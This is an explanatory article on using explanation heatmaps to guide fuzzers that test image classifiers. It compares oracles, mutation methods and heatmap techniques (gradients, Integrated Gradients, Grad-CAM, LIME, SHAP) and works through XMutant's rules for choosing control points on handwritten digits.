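# Using explanation heatmaps to guide test generation for image classifiers

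## What is fuzzing an image classifier, and where does a heatmap come in?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool generates many inputs, feeds them to a program and checks for misbehaviour. In an ordinary program, this is usually a crash, a failed internal check or a memory leak. Researchers have also applied fuzzing to image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A fuzzer for a classifier starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and keeps changing it until the network misclassifies it.

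Many of those changes have no effect on the classifier's answer. A heatmap-guided fuzzer is designed to make fewer of these ineffective changes. It first computes a heatmap, an array the size of the image that scores how much each pixel or area mattered to the classifier's decision. The scores then determine where the fuzzer makes its next change, and sometimes the direction of that change. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer of this kind that reshapes handwritten digits. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents another, BayesWarp, which alters the pixels of digits and photographs.

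### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier takes an image as a block of numbers. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255, so each image is 784 numbers. The classifier is a neural network, which passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which take a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and apply a simple function to it. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of labelled images, until the outputs mostly match the labels.

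The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into confidences:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest confidence. A clean 3 might get 0.97 for "3", 0.02 for "8" and the remaining 0.01 spread over the other eight digits. If a few changes to the image shift the confidences to 0.48 for "3" and 0.50 for "8", the answer becomes "8", but nothing else about the program's behaviour changes.

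Classifiers are awkward to fuzz because they return a list of confidences for any input. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) contrast them with a square-root function, which should raise an exception when it receives a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal. Since the tester can't rely on a crash to reveal a wrong answer, they need a separate rule for deciding whether an answer is wrong, which software engineers call an oracle.

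The obvious oracle for a new picture is a person, but having people check thousands of generated pictures would defeat the purpose of generating them automatically. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that test generators therefore tend to start from a picture with a known label and change it only slightly, assuming that the label still applies. The oracle then only has to compare the classifier's new answer with the old label. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as checking relations among several related runs of a program instead of checking each output against the truth. The assumption about the label can be wrong. For example, bending a 3 far enough turns it into an 8, and the oracle then records a failure even if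 the classifier correctly answers "8".

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses two other oracles in testing its tool, LATTE. The first, for a single classifier, records a failure when the classifier's answer on the changed image differs from its answer on the original. If the classifier got the original right, this is the same test as comparing with the label. The second, for a pair of classifiers, records a failure when the two disagree about an image. It needs no label, but it doesn't show which classifier is wrong, and it misses every image on which both make the same mistake.

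*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses a more sensitive oracle. Its tool, DETECT, can flag a large shift in the logit even when the predicted label stays the same, provided the change concerned something irrelevant to the task, such as the eyebrows in a picture that the classifier checks for glasses. Failure counts under this rule are therefore not comparable with those under the label rule.

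### The loop

With an oracle in hand, the basic procedure is short:

1. Take a seed, an image that the classifier already labels correctly.
2. Mutate it, which means making one change to it.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Apply the oracle.
5. If the oracle reports a failure, save the image. Otherwise return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Images that the classifier already gets wrong are no use as seeds, because they are failures before the fuzzer changes them. In the XMutant experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 2,000 digits from MNIST and discarded 23 for this reason. The budget is the number of mutations, or the time, that the fuzzer may use on each seed. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 mutations per digit. Some testers limit the whole campaign instead; *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses a limit of 15,000 rounds. A fair comparison needs some limit,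 because a random fuzzer with unlimited time will also find failures eventually.

Step 5 involves several decisions. XMutant keeps each mutated digit and mutates it again, so small changes accumulate, and it stops working on a seed after the first failure. BayesWarp continues after the first failure. It targets one wrong class, collects as many failures as it can within a fixed budget, and then targets another. "Failures found" can therefore mean the number of seeds for which the fuzzer found a failure or the number of failing images it produced, and the second can be many times the first.

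Coverage-driven fuzzers add a queue of images to mutate. They usually measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold, or some refinement of it. In the version that Vekariya and colleagues describe, the fuzzer adds a mutated image to the queue if it raises coverage and discards it otherwise. If an image is misclassified, the fuzzer removes it from the queue and counts it as a failure.

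### Three ways to change a picture

A fuzzer can change an image's pixels directly. DeepXplore, an early tool of this kind, brightens or darkens a whole image, or covers part of it with a small patch of random pixels, such as a speckled square over one corner of a handwritten 7. This method works on any image, but only a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids are recognisable pictures, so the changes can easily produce an image that isn't recognisable. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) ran a search over the raw pixels of digits in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, and the results looked like digits under static, or like static alone.

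A second method is to mutate a semantic representation, a short description of the image's meaningful parts that a program can use to redraw it. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, created one for digits in their tool DeepJanus. A tracing program converts the 28-by-28 grid into Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. Moving a control point bends the stroke, and a drawing library then turns the curves back into a 28-by-28 grid. In one of their examples, the upper part of a "5" has curled into a circle, so the digit could be mistaken for a 9.

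The digit 3 that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate XMutant has 13 control points, so 26 coordinates describe it instead of 784 pixels. But someone has to devise a description for each kind of image. This is manageable for digits, although Kang and colleagues doubt that anyone could do it by hand for a collection as varied as ImageNet, whose photographs span a thousand categories.

Their own tool, SINVAD, takes a third approach. It uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a given collection. The model turns a latent code, which is a list of numbers, into an image. SINVAD encodes a seed, adds a random amount to one number in the code, and decodes the result into a new image. The code for an MNIST digit has 400 numbers, which is not dramatically fewer than the image's 784 pixels, so the benefit must come mostly from the decoder, which has learned to produce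 digits and seldom produces anything else.

In DETECT, for example, altering one number in the latent code of a generated face changes the eyebrows and leaves the rest of the face nearly the same. But DETECT reports that adding or removing glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows too. The quality of the tests also depends on the quality of the generator.

### Testing and attacking

Changing pixels until a network errs may sound like an adversarial attack, and the two do overlap. An attacker looks for a small change, often invisible to a person, that fools the model. A standard recipe uses the gradient, which tells for each pixel whether brightening it would increase or decrease the classifier's loss, a measure of its error:

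δ = α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, f the classifier, L the loss and α the step size. The attacker adds δ to the image, keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit ε, and repeats. A better attack succeeds more often within that limit.

A tester wants varied failures that could plausibly occur in use. Kang and colleagues doubt that carefully crafted noise matters much for testing, since it is unlikely to occur in practice. The size of a change is also a poor guide to how realistic it is. Fog alters nearly every pixel of a street scene, far more than an attacker would normally allow, but a car's camera may well record such an image. For this reason, Vekariya and colleagues drop the usual limits on the size of a change and mutate their seed images with fog, rain and blur.

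The difference is more in aim than in method. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzer that can mutate images with either the attack formula above or random noise. Its oracle checks whether the classifier's answer changes within set limits on each pixel. Riccio and Tonella regard pixel-level generators in general as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. BayesWarp lowers the confidence in the original class and raises the confidence in a chosen wrong one, much as a targeted attack would, but Duan and colleagues judge it by the number and variety of its failures and by how close the images stay to the original data.

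### Where the heatmap comes in

In each round, a fuzzer chooses which seed to use, which part of it to change, what kind of change to make, in which direction, and what to keep afterwards. Fuzzers differ in which of these choices they make at random.

| Choice | Random | Coverage-driven | Heatmap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which seed | In turn, or by chance | Often images that raised coverage | Usually in turn; the heatmap has no say |
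| Which part | By chance, or the whole image | Often the whole image | Areas with high heat, or parts near them |
| Which kind of change | From a fixed menu | From a fixed menu | From a fixed menu |
| Which direction | By chance | By chance, or computed to activate more neurons | From the heatmap in XMutant; from a separate search in BayesWarp |
| What to keep | Failures | Failures, and images that raise coverage | Failures |

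Fuzzers use coverage mostly after a mutation, to grade the result, and use a heatmap beforehand, to guide the mutation. But coverage can also inform the choice or direction of a mutation, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. DeepXplore, for example, crafts its pixel changes to activate more neurons.

The choice of seed matters, but a heatmap of a single image doesn't help with it. Vekariya and colleagues measured the percentage of available seeds that ever led to a failure under different selection rules, averaged over four image collections. It was only 7% under an older rule that picks from the five newest images in the queue plus one at random. It was 65% under a rule that makes an image less likely to be picked each time the fuzzer uses it, and 78% under their own rule, which caps the number of mutations per original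 seed at 100. A heatmap-guided fuzzer could also use such a rule.

The heatmap also has to suit the type of mutation. A pixel fuzzer can use the heatmap's scores directly, while XMutant has to transfer them from pixels to control points. DETECT mutates numbers in a latent code, which have no location on the image, so it applies the explanation method to the code itself to score those numbers.

To change the 3 with its 13 control points, a random fuzzer picks one point, each with the same chance, and an angle anywhere in the full circle. It moves the point a small distance in that direction, redraws the digit and runs the classifier. Moving the point at the tip of the upper stroke, for example, might make the stroke slightly longer while the classifier still answers "3". The fuzzer then picks another point and angle, and the new move may well undo some of the previous change.

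XMutant starts from the same 3 but computes a heatmap first. Suppose the heat is strong at the lower left, where the stroke of a 3 stops and that of an 8 would continue. XMutant weights each control point by the heat around it and picks one at random using those weights, so it picks hot points more often but not every time. If it picks the point at the lower left, it moves that point towards the heat-weighted centre of the surrounding pixels, which lies further down in the illustration by Chen and colleagues. It then redraws the digit and runs the classifier. If the classifier still outputs "3", XMutant computes a new heatmap for the altered digit and repeats the process. The seed, the oracle and the range of step sizes are the same as for the random fuzzer, but each round takes longer because XMutant also computes a heatmap.

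## How are the heatmaps computed, and what does each kind tell a fuzzer?

Computing a heatmap can take one extra pass through the network or a thousand, depending on the method, and XMutant computes one after every mutation. The methods also measure different things. In some heatmaps, a pixel is hot if changing it slightly would move the classifier's score. In others, a pixel is hot if it raised the score compared with a blank image, and changing it slightly may have no effect.

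Two operations take up most of the computing time. A forward pass runs an image through the network and produces the class scores. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse and produces the derivative of one chosen score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. A backward pass takes time of a similar order to a forward pass, however many pixels the image has. Anyone who can submit images to a classifier can run forward passes, but a backward pass requires access to the network's weights.

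### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest heatmap is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score for class c near a given image by a weighted sum of its pixels:

S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x

One backward pass gives the weights w. A pixel's heat is the absolute value of its weight. In a colour image, each pixel has three weights, and its heat is the largest of their absolute values. The score S_c is the logit, not the confidence that softmax produces from it.

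A small change to a hot pixel therefore affects the score a lot, which is close to what a fuzzer needs to know. But taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. If a pixel's derivative is −4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, brightening it by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.4, and darkening it raises the score. A derivative of +4 reverses these effects, but both pixels get a heat of 4. The standard attack recipe instead keeps the sign of a closely related derivative and discards the size.

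Gradients are also unstable. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph along a short line of random noise, too little for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. A pixel that is hot in one map may therefore be cold in the map of an image that looks identical. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient maps of n noisy copies:

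M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map, and each copy receives fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, which on MNIST would be 26 to 51 grey levels. Using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. No correct heatmap exists to compare with, so they judged the maps by eye, mostly on photographs. Noise of that size is plainly visible, so the averaged map describes the classifier's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood than the gradient does. The averaged map is therefore probably better suited to a fuzzer that makes visible changes than to one that makes tiny changes.

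Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends on the images. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative means a brighter pixel there supports the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give derivatives of opposite sign. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for such images. Chen and colleagues treat SmoothGrad as an unsigned measure of sensitivity.

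Gradient maps also tend to contain a few pixels with far higher values than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues cap these at the 99th percentile, because otherwise the map can look almost entirely black. The cap also matters if a fuzzer rescales the heat to between 0 and 1, as XMutant does. Without it, one extreme pixel can push the others close to 0, and the fuzzer would then keep choosing the same spot.

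### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be zero at a pixel that the classifier depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output f rises with x from 0 until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. Here x can stand for the amount of ink in one stroke of a digit, and f for the score. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. A fuzzer that follows the gradient would mutate other parts of the image, although erasing this stroke would lower the score from 1 to 0.

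SmoothGrad hardly helps here. With noise at 20% of the range from 0 to 2, the standard deviation is 0.4. A noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if it falls below 1, which is 2.5 standard deviations away. Only about 0.6% of copies do, so the average gradient over 50 copies would still be exactly 0 nearly three times out of four.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, instead adds up the gradients between the image and a baseline x′, usually a black image:

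IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

1. Create m images that fade in evenly from the baseline to the input.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on each.
3. Average the m derivatives of each pixel.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value.

In the example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The contributions always add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and a tester can use it to check whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

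A fuzzer that follows Integrated Gradients would mutate the stroke first, but thinning it slightly, from 2 to 1.5, leaves the score at 1. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change to the stroke, whereas Integrated Gradients gives the effect of the stroke as a whole. Which is more useful depends on how much the fuzzer can change the image. XMutant's mutations accumulate, so it could eventually thin the stroke enough to lower the score, though the score would stay at 1 until then. A fuzzer with a tight limit on the total change might never get that far.

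This also happens when the curve is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034 but Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 0.993.

Integrated Gradients keeps the sign of each pixel's contribution, so it separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found positive contributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them.

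However, a pixel with the same value as the baseline has a difference of 0 in step 4, so its contribution is 0 no matter how sensitive the classifier is to it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for any method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. If black is 0, for example, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. On MNIST with a black baseline, only inked pixels can be hot. The gaps on the left of a 3, where extra ink would turn it into an 8, are always cold, although the plain gradient can be hot there.

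### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Most image classifiers have been convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Deeper filters respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and their grids still roughly follow the layout of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the heatmap from the last of these layers. With Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, Z for the number of cells in it and y for the logit of the class:

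αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

The first line averages the derivatives over a feature map to get a weight for its pattern. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0, leaving only the areas that support the class. The method then enlarges the result to the size of the image. It needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

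The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a large network for photographs, it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map easily locates a cat but doesn't show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. A fuzzer could use it to choose a region, but not a detail as small as a stripe. The digit classifier that Chen and colleagues tested has only two convolutional layers and one pooling layer. Pooling shrinks the grid, so with just one such layer the map should be much finer relative to the image.

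Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal, whereas some pixel-level methods gave nearly identical maps for the two. A fuzzer could therefore also use Grad-CAM to compute the map for a wrong class and find the areas that already support it.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, argue that plain averaging favours large parts. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells detect parts of an object that cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a derivative of 1 in each of those cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly disappears from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own coefficient and drops negative derivatives:

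wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ · max(0, ∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

aᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ² / (2gᵢⱼ² + gᵢⱼ³ · ΣAᵏ), where gᵢⱼ = ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

S is the logit, Y is exp(S), and ΣAᵏ is the sum over all cells of the feature map. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, apart from a common factor. The smallest part now has more than half the weight of the largest. One backward pass is still enough, because the formula uses only powers of the first derivatives. This is useful for a fuzzer because a small detail, such as the tip of a stroke, stays hot enough to be chosen.

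Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the heatmaps by multiplying each image by its map and classifying the result. On ImageNet, the classifier's confidence fell by 37% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 47% with Grad-CAM. This may overstate Grad-CAM++'s advantage, because a map that highlights more of the image also preserves more of it. A fuzzer gains little from a map that highlights almost the whole image.

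*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) disputes the derivation and its numerical stability, and finds that Grad-CAM++ behaves very nearly like Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed. The example with 15, 4 and 2 cells has no negative derivatives, so removing them would leave Grad-CAM's weights unchanged and the small part would still fade. If the finding holds generally, Grad-CAM++ does less to keep small parts visible in real networks than the example suggests.

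### LIME and SHAP

The methods so far need gradients. A surrogate explanation only needs the classifier's answers: it fits a simple model to those answers near one image, and the simple model's coefficients become the heatmap. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

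1. Split the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. There are typically about 100.
2. Make 1,000 copies. In each copy, toss a coin for every patch, and on tails replace the patch with its average colour.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its confidence in the class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the confidence from which patches are present.

The fit minimises

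Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β · zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where zᵢ lists the patches present in copy i as ones and zeros, yᵢ is the confidence, and πᵢ gives more weight to copies with fewer patches missing. The last term keeps the coefficients β small. Each coefficient is the heat of its patch, and a negative one means that the patch counts against the class.

LIME needs so many copies because each forward pass returns only one number for the class. With 100 patches and a constant term, LIME's linear model has 101 unknowns, so even a perfectly linear classifier would need about 101 copies to determine them. Real classifiers aren't linear, and the random presence or absence of the other 99 patches obscures the effect of any one patch, so LIME needs many more copies to average out this noise. Trying every combination is impossible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019)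 uses LIME with 50 patches, which have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a million billion, and samples 1,000 of them. A backward pass avoids this problem because it returns the derivatives for all pixels at once.

The "local" in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also applies only loosely to images. With 100 patches, each kept or removed by a coin toss, nearly every copy is missing between 40 and 60. A copy missing half its patches still has a weight πᵢ of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the intact image. LIME therefore measures how much a patch matters when about half the picture is gone, which is very different from any single mutation a fuzzer makes.

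The heat LIME gives a shape depends on how many patches the shape crosses. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise, and ran LIME on it with an MNIST digit, replacing missing patches with black. If the shape falls in a single patch, that patch gets a coefficient of about 1. If it crosses p patches, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, because removing one patch only changes the output when LIME's random sampling has kept all the others. Each patch of a stroke that crosses five therefore gets a heat of only about 1/16, even though blacking out any one of them in the original image would change the output to 0.

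Patches of uniform colour are another weak point. Replacing such a patch with its average colour changes nothing, so its heat is near 0. The empty background around a digit therefore gets almost no heat, much as it does in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for smooth models the two methods give similar results once the Integrated Gradients values are summed over each patch.

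Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, propose SHAP, which replaces LIME's choice of weights with a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the M patches, and f(T) is the classifier's expected output when only the patches in the set T are known:

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! · (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T that exclude patch i. It is equivalent to adding the patches one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when patch i is added. As with Integrated Gradients, the values add up to a difference in output, here between the prediction for the image and the average prediction. The five patches that share a stroke would each get 1/5 instead of LIME's 1/16.

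The exact sum needs on the order of 2ᴹ evaluations, so Lundberg and Lee estimate it with Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to sampled copies as LIME does but weights the copies differently. For 100 patches, all copies missing exactly one patch have a combined weight of 1, and those missing exactly 50 have a combined weight of 0.04. Nearly complete and nearly empty images both count for much more than they do in LIME.

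Lundberg and Lee also ran a test that resembles fuzzing. On MNIST, they used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels to erase so that an 8 would become a 3, and the choices based on SHAP-like values shifted the classifier further. This test suits methods that score pixels by the effect of removing them, because turning an 8 into a 3 only requires erasing ink, while the reverse requires adding ink to blank areas. They worked with single pixels instead of patches, and both LIME and SHAP used 50,000 samples.

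SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, while the Shapley-type method gives half to each. A fuzzer that makes small changes should follow Integrated Gradients here, because slightly lowering the input at 3 has no effect. A fuzzer that erases whole areas could use either method, because setting either input to 0 brings the output to 0.

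### From a hot area to a wrong answer

None of these heatmaps shows which change will cause an error. The prediction changes only if another class's logit exceeds the current one's. Suppose the logit is 8 for the digit "3" and 5 for the digit "8", and a mutation in a hot area lowers them to 6 and 2. The mutation weakened the evidence for "3", as expected from its heatmap, but "3" now leads by 4 instead of 3.

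A mutation also usually changes many pixels at once, while a heatmap scores each pixel or patch separately. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interactions between inputs. Sarpong and Commey warn more generally against reading such scores as the causal effect of changing a feature.

A fuzzer therefore has to find the change some other way, such as the separate search that Duan and colleagues use in BayesWarp. A signed heatmap can help a little more. In XMutant's version for film reviews, one type of mutation adds a synonym to a word, so that "promptly" becomes "promptly and quickly". With LIME or Integrated Gradients, XMutant does this only to words that count against the classifier's current answer, to strengthen the opposing evidence. SmoothGrad doesn't distinguish these words from the others, so with SmoothGrad, XMutant applies the mutation whichever way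 the chosen word counts.

Different heatmap methods can also direct a fuzzer to quite different parts of an image. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. It is a separate question whether any of the methods reflects what the classifier really uses.

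### What a heatmap costs

The amount of computation multiplies when the fuzzer computes a new heatmap in every round. With XMutant's limit of 1,000 mutations per digit, a random fuzzer needs at most 1,000 forward passes. Grad-CAM++ adds at most 1,000 partial backward passes and could reuse the forward passes the fuzzer already runs to classify each image. SmoothGrad with 50 copies needs up to 50,000 passes in each direction, and Integrated Gradients needs between 20,000 and 300,000. LIME at its default setting would need a million forward passes. Chen and colleagues say LIME takes a lot of computation, and on digits they used only SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++.

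The number of passes doesn't translate directly into time, because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about 10 minutes per image on Inception, a large network for photographs, but that was in 2016. The measured overhead in fuzzing depends on the network and on how long the rest of each round takes.

| Method | What a hot area means | Sign | Detail | Access | Typical passes per heatmap |
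|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity: a small change moves the score | Usually dropped | Pixels | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity, averaged over noisy copies | Optional; XMutant drops it | Pixels | Gradients | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Contribution compared with a baseline | Signed | Pixels | Gradients | 20–300 forward and as many backward |
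| Grad-CAM | Contribution of patterns in the last convolutional layer | Positive only | Coarse grid | Gradients, convolutional layer | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | As Grad-CAM, with more weight for small parts | Positive only | Coarse grid | Gradients, convolutional layer | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| LIME | Contribution compared with hiding the patch | Signed | Patches | Answers only | 1,000 forward |
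| Kernel SHAP | Contribution averaged over orders of adding patches | Signed | Patches or pixels | Answers only | 50,000 forward for MNIST pixels |

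## How can a heatmap steer changes to the shape of a handwritten digit?

A heatmap of an MNIST digit contains 784 scores, one per pixel, but XMutant changes a digit by moving the control points of its curves. It therefore needs a rule that uses the pixel scores to choose a control point and, ideally, a direction to move it. After the move, XMutant redraws the digit and runs the classifier. If the classification is still correct, XMutant repeats the process with a new heatmap.

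Chen and colleagues use the same loop for film reviews and simulated roads, with words in the reviews and points along the roads taking the place of a digit's control points.

### From pixels to curves and back

XMutant uses the same curve description as DeepJanus. Its tracing program, Potrace, turns every pixel black or white, removes isolated specks and fits smooth curves to the contours of the result (Selinger, 2003, *Potrace*). Because these curves follow the edge of the ink, moving part of a curve outward thickens the stroke and moving it inward thins it.

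Each cubic piece of the outline has a start point P₀, an end point P₃ and two further points, C₁ and C₂, which bend it:

B(t) = (1 − t)³ · P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t · C₁ + 3(1 − t)t² · C₂ + t³ · P₃

As t goes from 0 to 1, B(t) traces the curve. The curve passes through P₀ and P₃ but only bends towards C₁ and C₂. Moving C₁ by one pixel moves any part of the curve by at most 4/9 of a pixel, whereas moving P₀ by one pixel moves that end of the curve by a full pixel. The random operator that Riccio and Tonella built for DeepJanus can pick any of these points. XMutant's weights depend only on a point's position and the heat around it, not on how strongly the point controls the curve.

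A drawing library then converts the curves back into pixels. Tracing discards the grey levels, so the redrawn digit differs slightly from the original even without a mutation. XMutant computes the heatmap on the redrawn version, which is the one it is about to change. A very small mutation can leave every pixel unchanged, so DeepJanus repeats the mutation until the redrawn digit differs from its parent.

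### Choosing a control point

XMutant scales the heat to between 0 and 1 and discards values below 0.1 as noise. It can then weight the control points in two ways. The simpler rule takes the average heat in a square window centred on the point:

wₖ = 1/(2d + 1)² · Σᵢ Σⱼ H[pₖ + (i, j)], with i and j running from −d to d

Here H is the heatmap, pₖ is the position of control point k, and 2d + 1 is the side length of the window. Chen and colleagues set d to 1, so each window is 3 by 3 pixels. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of picking its control point.

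In a master's dissertation, *ADS Testing with Attention*, Prazeres (2023) tested a forerunner of this rule that added up the heat in a 3 by 3 square around each control point and picked points at random, weighted by the totals. Prazeres also tried always moving the point nearest to the hottest area. With up to 1,000 mutations per digit, the random choice led to failures for 79 of 250 digits and the fixed choice for 52. The fixed choice tended to change the same few places repeatedly, while the random choice spread the changes more evenly over the digit. In a separate run, however, the fixed choice needed slightly fewer mutations per failure, about 410 on average compared with 425.

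XMutant also chooses points at random, to keep the tests varied, but it weights hot points much less heavily than Prazeres's method does. In Prazeres's pseudocode, the weight is *e* raised to the point's percentage share of the heat, so a point with 10% of the heat is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one with 8%. In XMutant, the hotter point is only 1.25 times as likely to be picked.

Small windows miss much of the heatmap. For the digit 3 with 13 control points, they cover at most 117 of the 784 pixels, and heat elsewhere doesn't affect the choice. Larger windows cover more but overlap, and some extend beyond the edge of the image. Chen and colleagues tried windows with sides of 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. SmoothGrad worked best with a side of about 5 and Grad-CAM++ with a side of 1, but the failure rates varied by no more than 2%, so the exact size seems to matter little.

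The more serious drawback is that the average heat in a window doesn't show which way to move the chosen point, so XMutant moves it at a random angle. Chen and colleagues added the second rule to overcome these limitations.

The second rule assigns every pixel to a control point, so no hot area is left out. It uses k-means, a standard method for sorting data into k groups. K-means normally assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. XMutant uses the control points as the starting centres and stops after one round. Stopping early makes sense, because further rounds would move the centres away from the control points. Chen and colleagues write that the clustering uses the pixels' "values", which is ambiguous, but with these starting centres it most likely assigns each pixel to the nearest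 control point. With 13 points, a cluster has about 60 pixels on average.

The weight of control point k is then the sum, over the pixels in its cluster, of heat divided by distance:

wₖ = Σᵢ H[pᵢ] / dᵢ, where dᵢ = max(1, ‖pᵢ − pₖ‖)

The minimum distance of 1 avoids dividing by zero when a pixel lies exactly at the control point.

Suppose a control point is at (2, 2) and its cluster contains three pixels whose heat is above the cut-off:

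| Pixel | Heat | Distance from (2, 2) | Heat divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0.9 | 2 | 0.45 |
| (5, 2) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 |
| (4, 3) | 0.3 | 2.24 | 0.13 |

The control point at (2, 2) has a weight of about 0.78. If the only other control point has a weight of 0.196, XMutant picks the first one 80% of the time. Under the window rule, the first point would have a weight of 0, because the nearest hot pixel is two columns away and a 3 by 3 window reaches only one. XMutant would then never pick that point, despite the strong heat nearby.

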